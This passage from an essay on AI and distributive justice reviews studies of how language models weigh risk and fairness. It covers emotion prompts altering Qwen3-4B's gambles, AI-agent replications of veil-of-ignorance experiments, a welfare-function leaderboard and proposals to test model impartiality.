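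Tak's team also found that a few words about emotion could override Qwen3-4B's attitude to risk. When told to act as a frightened person, the model almost never gambled, even when the gamble was clearly better on average. When told to act angry, it sometimes gambled even when the gamble was worse on average. Its reasoning often treated the emotion as part of the task. In one example, it calculated that the risky option would save more lives on average, then chose the safe one because it was supposed to be afraid. When the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly, without mentioning an emotion, the effects were smaller and more like those in people.

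This sensitivity differs from the steadiness that Mikaelson's team found in larger models. The team added sentences saying that the tokens mattered a great deal or that a financial adviser would check the answer, but none told the model to adopt a character. A model may ignore irrelevant details and still obey an instruction to be cautious. That would help a user who wants a cautious proxy, but it would also let whoever writes the instructions change the advice.

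### From bets to policy advice

To use any of these results in a policy model, we would have to decide whether a cautious choice reflects curvature or probability weighting. The next table shows the same choices interpreted both ways. It also includes a plain bet in dollars, on which GLM-5.2 was much more cautious than when playing for tokens.

| Model and bet | Result | γ if the cause is curvature | k if the cause is probability weighting |
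|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 0 or 20 tokens | Worth 7.57 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, $5 million or $15 million | Gives up 8% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, same bet | Gives up 15% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, same bet | Gives up 24% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.2, $0 or $400 | Worth $65 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 have the same γ but very different values of k, so the ranking of the models depends on the interpretation, and the recommended policy can too. In the three-policy example, an adviser modelled on Sonnet 5 or GLM-5.2 would recommend staged release if probability weighting explains the model's choices. If curvature explains them, the adviser would recommend open release, because the figures already include curvature.

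Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. They argue that a neutral result is easier to interpret than a cautious one, since extra units of a good rarely become more valuable as someone gets more of them. A model that maximises the expected amount is therefore probably neutral towards risk. That inference is reasonable, but such a model isn't necessarily a good adviser, because maximising the expected number of dollars means treating γ as zero and counting a dollar to a millionaire as equal to a dollar to a poor person.

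The tests also rely heavily on even odds. All the main bets in the Rethink Priorities study have a 50 percent chance of each result, and the smallest stated chance in Ge and colleagues' gambles is 10 percent. We therefore can't infer how a model would weigh the tiny chances in Pettigrew's argument about extinction from its choice about a coin toss for 20 tokens.

Policy questions rarely come with a list of outcomes and probabilities. An adviser has to decide which outcomes to consider, estimate how likely they are and choose what to count as a benefit. Each step can make the recommendation more or less cautious before the adviser applies any rule for gambles. Ge and colleagues found some evidence that these steps matter. When they replaced stated odds with lists of past results, the leading conversational models moved sharply away from expected value, while the leading reasoning models changed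 much less. Mikaelson and colleagues also cite studies in which models' stated preferences were only weakly related to how they acted as agents.

In one scenario, a health official must recommend one of two drugs for a fatal disease. The first gives patients 8.5 more years on average. The second gives half of the patients 15 more years and the other half 2. The second drug is a gamble for each patient, but across thousands of patients the official can be almost sure that about half will gain 15 years and half will gain 2. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro treated this choice almost exactly like a bet with the same numbers and no story. Like Harsanyi, they treated a known distribution among people as a lottery with equal chances, although nobody had asked them to imagine being one of the patients.

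## Language models choosing principles of distribution

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents four principles of distribution and asked them to agree on one, a choice the models in the drug scenario were not asked to make. The study repeated an experiment in which most groups of university students had rejected both Harsanyi's principle and Rawls's.

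### Students behind a veil

In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested two predictions they drew from Rawls: that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) describes the whole series of 98 experiments in Canada, the United States and Poland.

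Five students at a time read about four principles:

- maximise the lowest income, which stood for Rawls's view
- maximise the average income, which stood for Harsanyi's
- maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum income
- maximise the average while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest

Students who preferred a minimum or a limited gap had to name the amount. After passing a test on the principles, each student applied them in four practice rounds, drew a slip that assigned an income class, and received a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what the student would have received under the other principles.

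Then, for higher stakes, the group had to agree on one principle by unanimous secret ballot. The students knew that their principle would determine an income distribution and that each of them would get a random place in it, but they didn't know which distributions were available. If they failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

The students' booklet used the following example. The averages in the last row are calculated from the class shares that Deck and colleagues report.

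| Income class | Share of people | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
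| Average | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

Maximising the average income selects distribution 1, and maximising the lowest income selects distribution 4. Guaranteeing a minimum of $14,000 selects distribution 3, which has the higher average of the two distributions that meet it. Limiting the gap to $15,000 selects distribution 2.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. About three quarters chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and the pattern was similar at all four universities. In their discussions, students said that nobody should go hungry or homeless, but they also wanted to reward people for working. The minimum they chose averaged between $10,000 and $11,500 at the North American universities and almost $20,000 in Poland.

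### Why a guaranteed minimum fits neither theory

The students' favourite principle gives the poorest people absolute priority until they reach the minimum, and no special weight after that. Rawls would still favour them once they had reached it. He would choose distribution 4 over distribution 3 because it gives the poorest class $1,000 more, even though the average is $1,800 lower. Harsanyi would let large enough gains for other people outweigh any shortfall below the minimum.

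The principle also gives little guidance until somebody sets the minimum. In the students' example, a minimum of $12,000 leads to the same distribution as maximising the average, and a minimum of $15,000 leads to the same one as maximising the lowest income. In the earlier example of three AI policies, an adviser would recommend open release if she guaranteed everyone 20 points, staged release if she guaranteed 30, and the moratorium if she guaranteed 45.

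Rawls considered mixed principles of this kind in 1971 and rejected them. In the 1990s he accepted that one with a guaranteed minimum was a reasonable liberal alternative to the difference principle, which he still preferred.

The vote is weaker evidence against Harsanyi than it looks, because he wanted to maximise average utility and the experiment offered the option of maximising average income. If the figures are incomes to live on, an expected-utility maximiser behind the veil would choose distribution 3 at any γ between about 1.35 and 8. So would someone who applied Buchak's rule to the incomes with r(p) = p². The students were playing for a few dollars, and the curvature of the utility function hardly matters for such small sums. But they talked about hunger, housing and crime, which suggests that many of them were imagining real incomes.

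Rawls could object that his parties choose for life and for their descendants, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit that no wording could turn their payments into lifetime wages. Still, the students did not know which distributions were available, a condition that resembled the lack of probabilities Rawls thought favoured maximin, and almost none of them chose his principle.

### AI agents in the students' place

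Deck and colleagues told their agents to behave like college students. The agents spoke in turn for up to ten rounds, could read the earlier discussion, and received payments as changes to an imaginary bank balance. Unlike the students, they couldn't propose principles of their own.

The main replication used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers repeated it with three Chinese models (from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba) and three other American models (one from OpenAI and two from xAI). The table counts groups.

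| Group's choice | Students | Gemini | Chinese models | Other US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that the Gemini agents favoured the same principle as the students but agreed on it more uniformly. Much of that difference comes from the seven student groups that failed to agree. According to Frohlich and Oppenheimer, every such group in their experiments was Polish, and the experimenters in Poland had ended the session at the first impasse. Groups that could talk as long as they liked always agreed. Among the groups that reached agreement, 23 of 27 student groups and 29 of 30 Gemini groups chose the guaranteed minimum, a gap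 that could easily be due to chance.

The difference between the Chinese and American models is harder to dismiss. Fourteen of 33 groups of Chinese models chose Rawls's principle, compared with 4 of 33 groups of the other American models and none of the Gemini groups. But with only three models from each country, one unusual model could account for much of the difference, so it may not reflect anything shared by Chinese developers or Chinese training data.

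Language mattered in a different way. The researchers ran 34 Gemini groups in each of three languages.

| Language | Average with a guaranteed minimum | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 6 |
| Spanish | 17 | 2 | 15 |

Spanish-speaking agents started with more varied preferences and often failed to agree on a principle. Of the 19 groups that did agree, 17 chose the same principle as the English-speaking groups. Language therefore had much more effect on whether groups reached agreement than on which principle they chose.

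It is unclear how far any of these choices reveal a model's own preference. The agents were playing the role of students, and the models may have learned the result of the original experiment, which is well known, from their training texts. Testing new principles, or ones whose popularity among people nobody has yet measured, would reduce the second problem.

### Are the models utilitarian?

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the 20 models tested as strongly utilitarian. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned a series of 50 tasks, such as mathematics problems, to 12 townspeople, who were smaller language models of very different ability. Townspeople earned a commission for each assignment, whether or not they succeeded, and the mayor could reassign a task after a failure. The study measured each townsperson's welfare by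 the number of assignments they received.

They scored each mayor by the formula

Score = (1 − Gini) × (correct answers / computing cost)

The Gini coefficient measures inequality in the number of assignments. It is 0 if everyone receives the same number and approaches 1 if one person receives them all. The next table compares the best and worst models with three simple rules. The figures summarise 63 series of tasks, so the score only roughly equals the product of the other two columns.

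| Mayor | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the most efficient so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, ranked first | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, ranked last | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and the rules based on equality and efficiency beat all of them.

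The benchmark's efficiency measure is closer to productivity than to welfare, so these measures don't support the label "utilitarian". A utilitarian mayor would maximise the townspeople's total welfare. If every commission is worth the same, it makes no difference who gets a task, and a failure even adds to the total because the second attempt pays another commission. If commissions matter less to people who already have many, she should share them out equally. She has a reason to favour the most able townspeople only if somebody benefits from the correct answers, and the benchmark doesn't count that benefit as welfare.

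The models did not pursue productivity very well either. The most efficient model scored 69.5, far below the simple rule's 122.2. GPT-5-High had the lowest equality score of all the models and the second-lowest efficiency score. Shi and colleagues found that it and several other leading chat models relied heavily on the test scores in the townspeople's initial profiles, sometimes more than on the townspeople's actual performance. Some of the inequality therefore came from poor judgement about who was efficient.

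The researchers also report that models became more utilitarian when they had to explain each choice in a single sentence. In their detailed figures, inequality rose in most of the nine models tested this way, but efficiency rose in only five. The researchers had prompted every mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", without specifying how to balance the two. When they promised a reward for equal distributions, GPT-5-High's equality score rose from 0.41 to 0.56, so its original balance wasn't firm.

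The benchmark's formula is close to Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², which is equivalent to multiplying the average of a good by 1 − Gini for that same good. For open release in the three-policy example, the average is 70 and the Gini coefficient is 0.274, so the product is 70 × 0.726 = 50.8, the same as under Buchak's rule. The benchmark instead multiplies equality in assignments by efficiency in answering questions, so its score doesn't measure anyone's welfare.

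All of the models date from 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-5.6 have since appeared, so the ranking is a poor guide to current models.

### Equality in one test and not in another

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports almost the opposite result. Eleven models weighed four principles of medical ethics against one another, and justice ranked first for every model, with win rates from 57 to 70 percent. The models mostly interpreted justice as equal distribution of resources, and put it ahead of benefit to patients. Both this study and the benchmark that classified most models as utilitarian tested GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

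The form of the question may explain part of the contrast. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro with people on problems of dividing goods. In one example, Ann values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Bob values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Ann receives | Bob receives | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | What the division achieves |
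|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | Second | 80 | 40 | Highest total |
| First | Second and third | 45 | 65 | Highest minimum |
| Third | First | 35 | 35 | Equality, with one good thrown away |

People often chose the most equal division. The models rarely did when they had to devise a division themselves, unless the most equal one also left nobody preferring another person's share. But when the researchers gave them a list and asked for the fairest option, GPT-4o and Claude consistently preferred equality. Finding an equal division takes more calculation than recognising one, so the models' own proposals may partly reflect what they were able to calculate. When the prompt didn't ask for fairness, the models tended to maximise total value.

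Hosseini and Khanna found that all four models also made different choices when they were among the recipients, whereas people's choices didn't change significantly.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. Those people imagined being one of four pirates dividing a treasure of ten items. Some said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they would swap it for another pirate's. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the same answer as the person it was matched with 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Phi-4, a much smaller model.

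Models generally demanded a larger share than people did before calling it fair. They were also far more likely than people to accept swaps that helped both sides. People sometimes accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, but models almost never did. These answers concern a model's own imagined share, so we can't infer from them what it would recommend to a government. But they suggest that a model which takes on a role may also take on that role's interests.

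### People choosing a principle for an AI

Before these tests of models, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reported five studies in which 2,508 people were asked which principle an AI should follow. Participants who didn't know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that favour the worst off, and to endorse these principles on reflection.

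The researchers attribute the effect to greater concern for fairness, not to political views or attitudes to risk. This explanation fits Moehler's reading of Rawls better than the idea that the veil of ignorance simply turns inequality into a personal risk. It also fits the British survey by Cooper and colleagues, in which most people disliked inequality more than risk.

The result is consistent with the students' rejection of Rawls's principle, because people can favour the worst off more than they otherwise would and still refuse to give them absolute priority.

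### A view from everywhere

People placed behind a veil of ignorance in an experiment still know who they are. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) proposes that a language model might come closer to an impartial standpoint, because it has no class, race, nationality or childhood of its own but has learned from the writing of people with many identities. It might reach impartiality by accumulating identities rather than by removing them, which was Rawls's approach. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere", in contrast to Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere".

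Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and lists less flattering explanations for a model's apparent impartiality. The model might average the opinions in its training texts, which overrepresent affluent and English-speaking people. It might repeat the views of dominant institutions, or it might have learned in later training that developers reward inclusive language. The abstract mentions data comparing people with models before and after this later training, but the October 2026 draft proposes tests without reporting any results.

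In these tests, a model would judge policies without an assigned identity, with an assigned identity such as employer or worker, and behind a veil of ignorance. Some versions would use invented groups called Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar political positions. Another would make a historically dominant group the worst off, to test whether the model responds to actual disadvantage or to the usual labels.

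Neuman also wants to vary what the model knows behind the veil. One prompt would state only that the model doesn't know which position it will occupy, and another would give it an equal chance of each. The example of the three AI policies and five equal groups shows what this comparison could reveal.

| Model's rule | Odds unspecified | Equal odds stated |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average, assuming equal odds if none are given | Open release | Open release |
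| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², same assumption | Staged release | Staged release |
| Maxmin expected utility, admitting any odds | Moratorium | Open release |
| Maximin | Moratorium | Moratorium |

A model that switches from the moratorium to open release once it knows the odds is probably averse to ambiguity. A model that recommends the moratorium whether or not it knows the odds may be following maximin, or it may care about the worst-off group for reasons unrelated to risk. A single veiled prompt with unspecified odds can't distinguish these attitudes.

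Neuman's other condition needs more precise wording. The draft contrasts an equal probability of becoming each person with probabilities weighted by population. But if you are equally likely to be any person, your chance of joining a group is proportional to its size. The two conditions differ only if "equal" means an equal chance of joining each group. Suppose group 1 contains 60 percent of the population and the other four groups contain 10 percent each. Open release has the highest expected utility, 70, when each group is equally likely, but it falls to 45 when each person is equally likely, and staged release then leads with 50. Only equal chances for each person give everyone's interests the same weight, as Harsanyi intended.

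In the replication with AI agents, the Chinese models chose Rawls's principle much more often than the American ones, which gives some reason to doubt that models share one view from everywhere. However, those agents had instructions to behave like students, and Neuman wants to compare models given this kind of identity with models given none. Running the same models without the role would show how much of the difference remains.
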